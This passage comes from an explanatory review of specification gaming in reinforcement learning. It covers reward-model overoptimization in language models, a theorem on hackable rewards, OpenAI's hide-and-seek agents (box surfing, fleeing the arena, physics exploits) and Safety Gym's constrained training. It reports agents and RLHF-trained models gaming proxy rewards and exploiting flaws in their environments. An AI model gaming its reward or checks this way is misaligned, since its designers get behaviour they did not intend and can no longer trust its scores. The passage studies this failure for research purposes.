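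Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also used their RL formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final score rises by βd log k. The estimate fits the Pong result, but it rests on simplifying assumptions they had not tested.

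Their findings on capability look different from those of Pan and colleagues. They compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did. It gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Both results can be right. Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, and both models had already learned to imitate human-written answers before the optimization began. In the traffic simulation, the larger networks found a strategy that the smaller ones didn't. So greater size can make gaming worse, but it doesn't always.

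*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the RL formula fitted these methods well too. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls.

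### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is almost impossible to find a proxy that can't go wrong in this way, at least under a strict definition. The boat is the first example in their introduction, but the proof doesn't use it.

Take two reward functions, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected return that a policy gets under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

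J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves one return and worsens the other. If no switch between policies does this, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrated the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values each room at 1 point but the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 point from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and is worth 2.

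Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen. If the robot simply cleans some set of rooms, this pair is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can give up in exchange is the kitchen, so the owner may be no better off but is never worse off.

This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the kitchen with one that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing:

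| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean everything with probability 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The second policy is better according to the proxy and worse for the owner, so the pair is hackable after all.

The same trick gives a proof for agents that can choose a whole plan at random at the start. The proof mixes a best policy and a worst policy, which both rewards agree on, in different proportions. For any other policy, one mixture matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. For the kitchen robot, these mixtures have a 1/3 chance and a 0 chance of cleaning everything. If the two proportions differ, any mixture between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, as the 1/6 mixture does. An unhackable pair must therefore give the same proportion for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in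 the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extended this to agents that choose each action at random according to their current state. In their abstract, they say that for a pair of rewards to be unhackable, one must be constant, meaning it ranks all policies equally. The full theorem also allows the case where both rewards rank every policy identically, as with the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues studied. Neither exception is much use to a designer who wants a simpler stand-in for the real goal. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies.

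In DeepMind's boat race, going back and forth and sailing laps both earn 50 points, so those two policies alone don't make the reward hackable under this definition. But a boat that wastes its first two moves and then sails properly earns 47 points and completes twelve and a quarter laps. The reward is hackable because going back and forth earns more points than this policy despite a lower hidden score.

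A hackable reward need not lead to any actual hacking. A proxy reward counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever find those policies. Skalse and colleagues called their own definition arguably too strict. They noted that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would count against a dishwashing reward, because it has a low proxy return and a high true one. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the reward function alone, so a designer who wants assurance has to limit the policies, limit the optimization, or test the finished agent.

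### How much optimization can the data support?

Later theorists looked for the point at which optimization starts to do harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes a geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in which the possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training can improve both the proxy reward and the true reward while it moves through the interior. Once it reaches a face where the two disagree, it can raise the proxy further only by moving away from the true optimum.

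In a simpler model from 2026, the proxy is a weighted average of true quality and an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. To see how, suppose the proxy gives equal weight to accuracy and a confident tone, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with accuracy 0.9 and confidence 0.1 scores 0.5 and loses to one with accuracy 0.4 and confidence 0.9, which scores 0.65.

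Aouad and colleagues, in a preprint from September 2026, took up a question that Gao and colleagues had left open. The earlier work showed that more comparisons help but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues modelled the problem as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, using M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence. They proved that the average gain over the original model can't exceed

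σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. This limit holds however the designer uses the comparisons, so a cleverer reward model can't get around it.

The formula implies that more data raises the maximum gain very slowly. If 1 percent of answers suit a given prompt, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and 100 million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only 38 percent. The formula also suggests stopping when the KL divergence reaches the logarithm, which is about 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons. Letting the divergence grow beyond that can't raise the ceiling but risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

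Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can come within a constant factor of the ceiling, however large K is. So at least in their model, whether the true reward collapses under heavy optimization depends on the proxy, whereas in the formulas of Gao and colleagues it eventually does collapse.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on the amount of data fitted the results well, explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation, and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. Designers can use the formula to match the amount of optimization to the amount of feedback, which they could not do with the 2022 curves.

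But the judge in these experiments was again a model whose scores were correct by definition, so neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues could measure the error seen with the gripper, where the judge prefers something that only looks right.

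## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and what was unintended?

The hide-and-seek simulator tracks the position of every player and wall, so it can calculate exactly whether a seeker has a hider in view, and there is no judge for an agent to fool. The surprises that Baker and colleagues reported came mostly from other things a designer has to supply, such as the arena, the objects in it and the rules for moving them.

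### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. A player can move, grab an object in front of it and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Players receive the positions of objects and other players as numbers, but only for those in their line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of them. They also have 30 range sensors that measure distances all around them.

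A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40 percent, or 96 steps, is a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Hiders who stay out of sight for 100 of those steps and are seen in the other 44 end with 100 − 44 = 56 points, and the seekers end with −56. A player that leaves an 18-metre square around the play area gets −10.

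### How self-play trains both teams

Nobody programmed an opponent for the agents to practise against. In self-play, the same learning program controls both sides. Baker and colleagues used one neural network for every player, with an input that identified the player's team, and trained it by repeating four steps:

1. The current policy plays a large number of games against itself.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates how many points each player can expect from each moment onwards.
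3. Where a player did better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actions it took more likely. Where it did worse, training makes them less likely.
4. The updated policy takes over both teams for the next round of games.

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much the policy can change based on one set of games. With the setting that Baker and colleagues used, if a good action had a 10 percent chance of being chosen during those games, raising that chance above 12 percent does not improve the training objective any further until new games are played.

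This produces an arms race. Suppose a hider happens to drag a box across a doorway during the preparation phase, and its team scores 60 when the critic predicted 10. Training makes blocking doorways more common. Soon the critic predicts 60 for hiders whenever a box is across the door, and a loss for seekers who face one. If a seeker then happens to get over the wall, its result is far better than predicted, and training reinforces whatever it did. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) calls this kind of autocurriculum "exploration by exploitation", since the players find new strategies just by pursuing points.

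Two technical choices helped training. First, Baker and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.998. Hiders earn nothing from a fort until preparation ends, and at that rate a point earned 96 steps later keeps about 83 percent of its value. At 0.99, a common choice, it would keep only 38 percent. Second, they let the critic see the whole arena, including what was behind walls, although the players never could. When the critic was limited to the player's own view, with the same amount of compute, the agents never got past the stage where seekers use ramps.

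### The six stages

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts. They pushed boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and locked them, which kept the seekers out.

It took another 75 million games for the seekers to find an answer, which was to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump inside. The hiders needed only about 10 million more to counter that. They dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area during preparation, locked them there, and built their fort a safe distance away. (Some writers on AI risk have since read this move as a simple form of power-seeking.)

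Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the first four strategies had surprised the team. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use the locked ramps to get onto boxes, which were too high to climb otherwise. A seeker would drag a box next to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the fort. Baker and colleagues called this box surfing. After 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine, the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

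That last defence was only partly successful. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Baker and colleagues took this as evidence that the hiders divided the work between them. It is some evidence, but three hiders locked far fewer than three times as many boxes as one, perhaps because the number of boxes was limited. Their better evidence is that hiders often fetched separate boxes when they built a fort together.

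The episode counts are approximate. In the account above, ramp defence appeared after about 110 million games, but elsewhere in the paper Baker and colleagues say their default model needed 132.3 million to reach the same stage. They don't explain the difference. One figure may mark when the behaviour first appeared and the other when it became established, or the figures may come from different runs. The 132.3 million games took 34 hours of training, at more than a thousand games a second.

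The stages are partly a matter of judgement. Baker and colleagues trained the agents three times from different random starting points, tracked how far they moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and marked the stages on the resulting curves. Some transitions are easy to see on the curves. When the agents began building forts, for example, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. But box surfing raised box movement only slightly, so confirming it requires watching the agents play.

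### How much scale and variety did it need?

Training processed the games in large batches, by default 64,000 short segments of play each. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games the agents needed, although training took longer. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage. The paper says that these experiments "never converged", but OpenAI wrote more carefully in its blog post that the agents had not reached the stage in the allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it with more time.

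Baker and colleagues also tested what happens when the games vary less. They kept the batch size fixed and simplified the arena step by step. In every version in this table except the last, the objects and players started in random places.

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
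| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes, fixed starting places | None | 2 |

In two of the versions that stopped at the second stage, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields instead of building proper forts.

Baker and colleagues concluded that the progression is fairly robust as long as the environment varies enough, but the table supports a narrower claim. With random walls, they could cut the game down to one player a side and seven standard boxes and still get all six stages. Without walls, the progression broke down. Removing the walls reduces variety, but it also makes a fort more work to build. A hider can close off a walled corner with two boxes, but in an open arena it has to build every side before the seekers start moving. A lone hider may not have had time, which would also explain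 why larger teams got further.

A second arena also produced the first four stages, though it was much less varied than the main one. It had a single room in one corner, with fixed interior walls and one or two doors whose positions changed. Players couldn't lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders pulled it into the room with them and then blocked the doors. Having walls to build against may therefore have mattered as much as random variation.

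Small rule changes, such as a different minimum number of long boxes or a separate lock for each player instead of one for the team, could also drastically increase the training the agents needed. The six stages came from a game that its designers had adjusted until it worked well. This is normal in research, but it makes the stages weaker evidence about what competition produces in general.

### Which of the surprises were faults?

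These agents' unexpected behaviours have different causes, and a designer would have to address them in different ways, although people often list them together as examples of AI breaking its simulator.

Box surfing followed from a movement rule the designers had written. A player moves by applying a force to itself, and the rule allowed this even when the player wasn't touching the ground. A player standing on a box could therefore grab the box and move it along with itself. A real robot standing on a crate can't do this, because it needs something other than the crate to push against.

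By Baker and colleagues' explanation, surfing was possible because the movement rule allowed a force that it should not have, and the physics engine calculated the effect of that force correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. The distinction matters in practice because a designer could prevent surfing by allowing movement only on the ground, without changing the physics engine.

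The paper counts surfing and the defence against it as the fifth and sixth stages of its main result, and its discussion lists surfing first among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited. Both descriptions are fair, but accounts of the experiment tend to leave out that two of the six stages exist only because of a loose rule about movement. If the designers had tightened that rule before training, their first guess that the agents would stop at ramp defence might well have been correct.

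Running out of the arena was a different sort of problem. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the playing field in early versions had no boundary, and the hiders learned to run away forever. Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarized OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that in rare cases hiders would take a box with them and run endlessly. This satisfied the reward completely, since a distant hider behind a box is out of sight. The designers had assumed that everyone would stay and play, but the reward didn't require it. This is the closest parallel in hide-and-seek to the CoastRunners boat. The designers patched the reward with a 10-point penalty for leaving the area, but as with the boat, they could do so only once they knew about the loophole.

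Other exploits came from the physics engine. Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle sent it through the wall, where the seekers could never get it back. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air. No choice of reward would have made these moves physically sensible. Baker and colleagues wanted to prevent such behaviour, and they called finding ways to generate environments without it an important direction for research.

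### The seekers in the corner

The strangest result came from a variant of the game in which nothing malfunctioned. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets of food over the middle of an empty arena. Two seekers earned 3 points for each pellet that either of them collected, and three hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had seven long boxes, and they had 100 steps to prepare while the seekers were frozen in place. The hiders couldn't move for the last 60 of the game's 200 steps, so anything they built had to protect the food without them.

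After about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders were pushing the frozen seekers into a corner of the arena during preparation and walling them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. They used two boxes to make the trap secure. The designers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, but they never did. Baker and colleagues wrote that the trapping behavior was "completely surprising" to them.

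The strategy didn't exploit a flaw in the simulator, and it would work in a real arena with real boxes. The rules froze the seekers but didn't prohibit pushing them, and seekers sealed in a corner couldn't eat the food. This protected the food better than the fort the researchers had in mind. It failed only at their other aim of getting the agents to build something big, which the agents weren't rewarded for.

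The trap also persisted when Baker and colleagues adjusted a penalty on the hiders. In the main version, hiders received a small penalty for standing too close to the arena's edge after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the agents found the trap in half as much training, with one hider staying inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, training took twice as long, but the hiders learned to stay near the middle and use a long box as a pole to push the seekers away.

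Rewards for food worked more predictably when Baker and colleagues added them to the ordinary game. If the hiders could also earn points by eating while hidden, they built their forts around the food. In a harder version, a new pellet appeared elsewhere in a central square whenever a hider ate one, so the fort had to enclose the whole square. The hiders managed this after 15 billion samples when the square was a sixth as wide as the arena, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, the larger fort was too hard for training to find, and the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

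### Did the skills carry over to other tasks?

The agents looked as though they had learned to use tools. To test whether they had learned anything more general, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks for a single agent, with the same controls and the same kinds of object:

- **Object counting:** watch six boxes slide out of sight to the left or right, and predict how many went each way.
- **Lock and return:** find a box among six rooms, lock it, and go back to the starting point.
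- **Sequential lock:** lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms.
- **Construction from blueprint:** put boxes on one to four marked sites.
- **Shelter construction:** build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder.

OpenAI compared three networks as starting points for learning each task: one trained on hide-and-seek, one trained to seek out novel situations, and one with random weights.

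Hide-and-seek training helped slightly on three of the five tasks, the two locking tasks and the blueprint. In object counting, the agents that had explored for novelty did a little better than the hide-and-seek agents. In shelter construction, where the job was to put boxes around something else, the hide-and-seek agents only matched the network that started from random numbers, and took slightly longer to do so. They had spent much of their training putting boxes around themselves, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had learned how to build.

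The researchers proposed that the agents had the skill but stored it in a form that was hard to separate from the rest of the game. Where hide-and-seek training helped, they suspected that the agents were reusing general ways of representing the scene, not the building skills themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the possibility that the agents had learned a routine for hide-and-seek and nothing more general about boxes. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that it was unclear whether the agents organized their knowledge in a humanlike way.

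Baker and colleagues ran the same tests on agents from each of the six stages. First-stage agents, which had never used a tool, learned the building tasks about as well as later ones, which suggests that the stages were not steps towards general competence with objects. Memory and navigation did improve, and sixth-stage agents scored 20 percent higher than first-stage agents on the lock-and-return task. But first-stage agents were far better at counting than any others, and the ability disappeared as training went on.

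The agents could cope with modest changes to hide-and-seek itself. The hiders' reward declined only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of the usual one to three, or when there were one or two extra ramps. But their skills were of little use outside the game, which suggests that the agents had adapted to a niche. In the Quanta Magazine article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and other animals to solve problems they have never met.

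### Is competition better than curiosity?

Baker and colleagues also wanted to show that competition teaches more useful behaviour than intrinsic motivation, the usual way to train agents without giving them a task. Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for finding something new. In the simplest version, the software counts how often the agent has been in each state, and pays a bonus of

0.1 / √N

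for a state it has now visited N times. A first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent does best by going where it has rarely been.

When Baker and colleagues defined the state by only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around and pushed boxes to new places. When they included the boxes' rotation and velocity, or everything that a hide-and-seek player can observe, the agent moved the boxes much less.

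The number of possible states may explain why. The software divided each measurement into 30 intervals, so the position of one box on the floor has 30 × 30 = 900 possible values. Adding one angle and two velocities brings the total to more than 24 million. Almost every state is then new, whatever the agent does, and pushing a box across the room brings little more reward than nudging it. To make the method work, a designer has to decide which features are interesting, and Baker and colleagues argued that self-play doesn't need so much guidance. Random network distillation, a more advanced method, rewards the agent when one network fails to predict another network's response to what the agent observes. It did only slightly better with the full set of observations.

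The comparison is less decisive than it sounds because it measured how far agents and boxes moved, which Baker and colleagues described as a stand-in for meaningful interaction. An agent that pushes a box across the arena for no reason scores as well as one that is building a fort. Their claim that competition leads to more human-relevant behaviour rests on watching the agents. The transfer tests were more objective, and the hide-and-seek agents did only slightly better in them. The designers also gave the agents plenty of guidance, mostly through the environment rather than the reward. They chose a game that people already know rewards hiding places, supplied boxes that lock, and added a penalty when the hiders ran away.

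### What did later experiments find?

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) reproduced part of the progression in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They used the simpler arena with one room in the corner and obtained all four of its stages. Their method needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play. The replication isn't completely independent, since Yi Wu worked on both papers.

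They explained the saving with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player gets a point only for winning n rounds in a row, and the game stops as soon as that player fails to win a round. If both players choose at random, the chance of winning ten rounds in a row is 1 in 59,049, and almost every game ends before the players can learn anything about the last round. But if some training games start at the tenth round, the players can learn that round quickly, then the ninth, and so on backwards. The number of games they need grows in proportion to n, instead of tripling with each extra round.

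Chen and colleagues' method starts many hide-and-seek games from situations where the critic's estimates are still changing or uncertain. For instance, while the hiders are learning to build forts, many games start with hiders already in the room. This suggests that Baker and colleagues needed so many games partly because every game started from the beginning, and the agents rarely reached the situations they could learn most from.

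*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is much weaker evidence. Its agents could fly, which made ramps pointless, and only chasing and fort building clearly reappeared. Kamal and colleagues also rewarded hiders directly for blocking doors and windows and trained them through four levels of increasing difficulty. The original experiment mattered because its agents were never rewarded for using objects. Kamal and colleagues confuse games with steps when they claim to have cut the training for shelters from 25 million steps to 2.3 million. The original figure was 25 million games, or about 6 billion steps. They found that without the four levels their hiders learned only to run away, at least within the 3.3 million steps they allowed.

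Baker and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that competition in a rich enough world might produce ever more complex behaviour, but they conceded that their game would probably not go beyond six stages. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) still cites the game as part of open-ended RL, in which agents have no fixed final objective and must adapt to whatever situation they meet. Hide-and-seek is a limited example by that standard, because it is a single game with a single reward.

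DeepMind trained agents on a much broader range of games in XLand, a simulated world that generates both its terrain and its games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each player's goal from simple relations such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. They trained agents on about 700,000 games that did not include hide-and-seek, but the final agents could still play it. As hiders they moved away from the seeker, often going up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform, and as seekers they followed the other player closely to keep it in view.

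Stooke and colleagues then took 13 snapshots of the agent from different points in its last round of training and played every pair against each other in 1,000 worlds. From snapshot to snapshot, only the hiding improved for a while, then only the seeking, and the lead changed several times. This looks like the arms race in Baker and colleagues' paper, but the snapshots had never trained against one another. The researchers thought the agents had picked up the relevant skills from other games, including some in which their goal was to see a player who was busy with something else.

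So alternating progress by two sides doesn't show that each side's advances caused the other's. There is still a good case for an arms race in the original experiment, mainly because the counterstrategies were so specific. Dragging both ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them helps hiders only if seekers use ramps.

XLand's agents also transferred their skills much better. Stooke and colleagues gave them 100 million more steps of practice, about 30 minutes of training, on each of a set of hand-designed tasks. Their average scores rose from 39 to 77 percent of a generous upper limit, while agents trained from scratch reached about 9 percent and never scored on most of the tasks. The comparison with hide-and-seek is loose because the tasks and training methods were different, but it suggests that the hide-and-seek agents were narrow because they trained on one game, and that learning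 by trial and error doesn't inevitably produce narrow agents.

XLand's agents needed tasks of suitable difficulty as well as variety. The training software kept choosing new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. When Stooke and colleagues switched off only this selection process, performance among the weakest tenth of results fell by about 65 percent. In hide-and-seek, the opponents kept the difficulty suitable because they were always about as good as the player.

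Evidence of tool use in XLand is weaker. In one case, an agent had to reach an upper floor in a world without ramps. It threw objects until a slab happened to land leaning against the floor above, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might have thrown objects simply out of a habit of moving things around when it had no better plan. Their agents failed when a task needed several ramps, and fell into a chasm they could have crossed by building a ramp.

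The most recent version of the game, in *AgentGarten* (October 2026), has one hider and one seeker who take turns and receive images from their own point of view. Baker and colleagues had given their agents the positions of objects directly, so those agents didn't have to recognize a ramp in an image. Some of the early strategies still reappeared. A hider moved a panel to block an entrance, and a seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over. In another game, the seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. These are individual examples and don't include box surfing, but they make it less likely that fort building and ramp use were peculiar to OpenAI's original simulation.

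## What does Safety Gym test, and can constraints prevent such failures?

The hide-and-seek researchers learned about the gaps in their simulator by watching agents use them. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues decided beforehand what would count as unsafe, put many such hazards in a robot's path, and counted how often the robot ran into them. It is no surprise when a robot trained on reward alone drives through a danger zone, because the reward is for reaching a target and doesn't account for danger zones. Ray and colleagues wanted to know how much of the task a robot could still do if training also had to keep its unsafe contacts under a limit.

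### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

The suite has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for going forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs and 12 joints, and its designers built it so that random movements should keep it upright and carry it some distance.

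Each robot has the same three tasks. In Goal it has to reach a marked circle, in Button it has to press the highlighted button, and in Push it has to move a box into the circle. After each success the software picks a new target, and this goes on for 1,000 steps. The robot earns points for every success, plus smaller amounts for getting closer.

The arena can also contain five kinds of thing to avoid. Hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can pass through. Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move around quickly. The fifth kind is the wrong buttons in the Button task. At every step the cost is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 if it isn't, so nudging a vase counts the same as hitting a gremlin.

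Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three densities of obstacles to make 27 environments. Nine have no unsafe elements and are meant for debugging, and the other 18 have constraints. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorize one safe route. Each simulated distance sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the agent never has to work out whether the thing ahead is a vase or a goal. Safety Gym therefore tests whether agents learn to avoid dangers that somebody has already labelled, not whether they can recognize new ones.

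### Maximizing reward under a limit

Write r for the reward at each step, c for the cost and d for the limit. The problem is to find the policy that will

maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and the mathematics is older than deep RL. The usual alternative is a fixed penalty for each unsafe step, but the agent can still act unsafely if the penalty is too small. Ray and colleagues pointed out that a penalty that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything, and that the designer can't work out the right size before training. A penalty that eventually produces a safe policy may still allow a great deal of harm during training.

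A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty after each batch of episodes by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + K(J − d))

where λ (lambda) is the penalty for one unit of cost, J is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, and K is a step size.

Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is 25, K is 0.01, and the robot averages 60 unsafe steps per episode. λ rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, and the agent now trains on its reward minus 0.35 for every unsafe step. A short cut that takes five steps through a hazard and gains 2 extra points is still worth taking, because the total penalty is only 1.75. If the next batch averages 45 unsafe steps, λ rises by another 0.20 to 0.55. The penalty for the short cut is now 2.75, so the robot does better to go around. When the average falls to 20, λ falls by 0.05.

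In its release post, OpenAI described this approach as picking outcomes and leaving the trade-offs to the algorithm.

### What a limit of 25 allows

In the original experiments, d was 25 and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5 percent of its time in unsafe contact and still satisfy the constraint. The limit applies only to the average, so a robot would also pass if it had no unsafe contact in nine episodes and spent 250 steps in hazards in the tenth.

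Nobody would accept that limit for a machine working next to people, but it was set for comparing algorithms, and a user can choose a lower one. Ray and colleagues also mentioned stricter kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the probability of a high total or on the average over the worst episodes. Their benchmark results use only the limit on the overall average.

Once the robot is under the limit, it gains nothing by being safer. Ray and colleagues defended this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That is reasonable for something like wear on a robot's joints, but less convincing for collisions, where going from 24 to none is surely an improvement.

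They scored each training run on three measures. Two are the agent's average return and average cost per episode at the end of training. The third is the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Only the cost rate captures safe exploration in the strict sense, because an agent can be perfectly safe by the end of training after acting very dangerously earlier.

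A run exactly at the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so even that run would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which would include 2.5 million unsafe ones. The reason, according to Ray and colleagues, is that agents trained with standard methods have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They expected agents that store past experience or learn a model of their surroundings to do better.

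Ray and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the cost rate. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one, though the steady one is clearly preferable.

### The first results

Ray and colleagues tested two ordinary RL algorithms, PPO (used to train the hide-and-seek agents) and the related TRPO, each with and without a Lagrangian penalty. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the old one. They trained each algorithm three times in each of the 18 constrained environments.

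The table gives the averages, scaled so that PPO without constraints scores 1.0 on every measure. "Violation" is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit, divided by PPO's excess. If PPO ended with 125 unsafe steps per episode, it would be 100 over the limit of 25, and an algorithm with a violation of 0.026 would be 2.6 over.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
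| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a robot that steers around obstacles reaches fewer targets in 1,000 steps. How much is unclear, because Ray and colleagues didn't report the best return possible within the limit.

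The averages also hide large differences between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of the return and PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.348. With Doggo, they kept 0.054 and 0.0. The same family of algorithms could make Doggo walk well enough to score highly without constraints, and Point could complete tasks with constraints, but Doggo with constraints earned little or no return. PPO-Lagrangian's violation on Doggo was only 0.021, so it nearly passed the safety test while achieving essentially nothing, which is why cost has to be interpreted together with return.

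CPO did surprisingly badly. It came with a theoretical guarantee of nearly satisfying the constraint at every update, and its original 2017 paper reported that it outperformed a Lagrangian method. In Safety Gym, however, it kept most of the return largely by breaking the limit. The scoring rules rank any agent over the limit below every agent within it, so the extra return could not lift CPO above an agent that complied. On Doggo, its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which had no information about the constraint.

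Joshua Achiam was the lead author of CPO and a co-first author of the Safety Gym paper, so hostility to the method can't explain the result. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones. They left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version of CPO had included, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings didn't represent the best each algorithm could do.

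### Does a constraint just move the problem?

Constraints may not help with failures like the boat's, which happened because its designers wrote down the wrong reward. In constrained RL, designers write both a reward and a cost function, and they can get either one wrong. If they forget to penalize something harmful, the agent is free to do it. Ray and colleagues raised this objection and cited the CoastRunners post, which Amodei also co-wrote, as an example of the underlying problem.

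Safety Gym treats behavior as unsafe only if its cost function counts it. In the easier version of the Goal task, the arena includes one vase that the robot can knock over without a penalty, so a robot that smashes it still has a clean safety record. In the harder version, touching a vase counts as unsafe.

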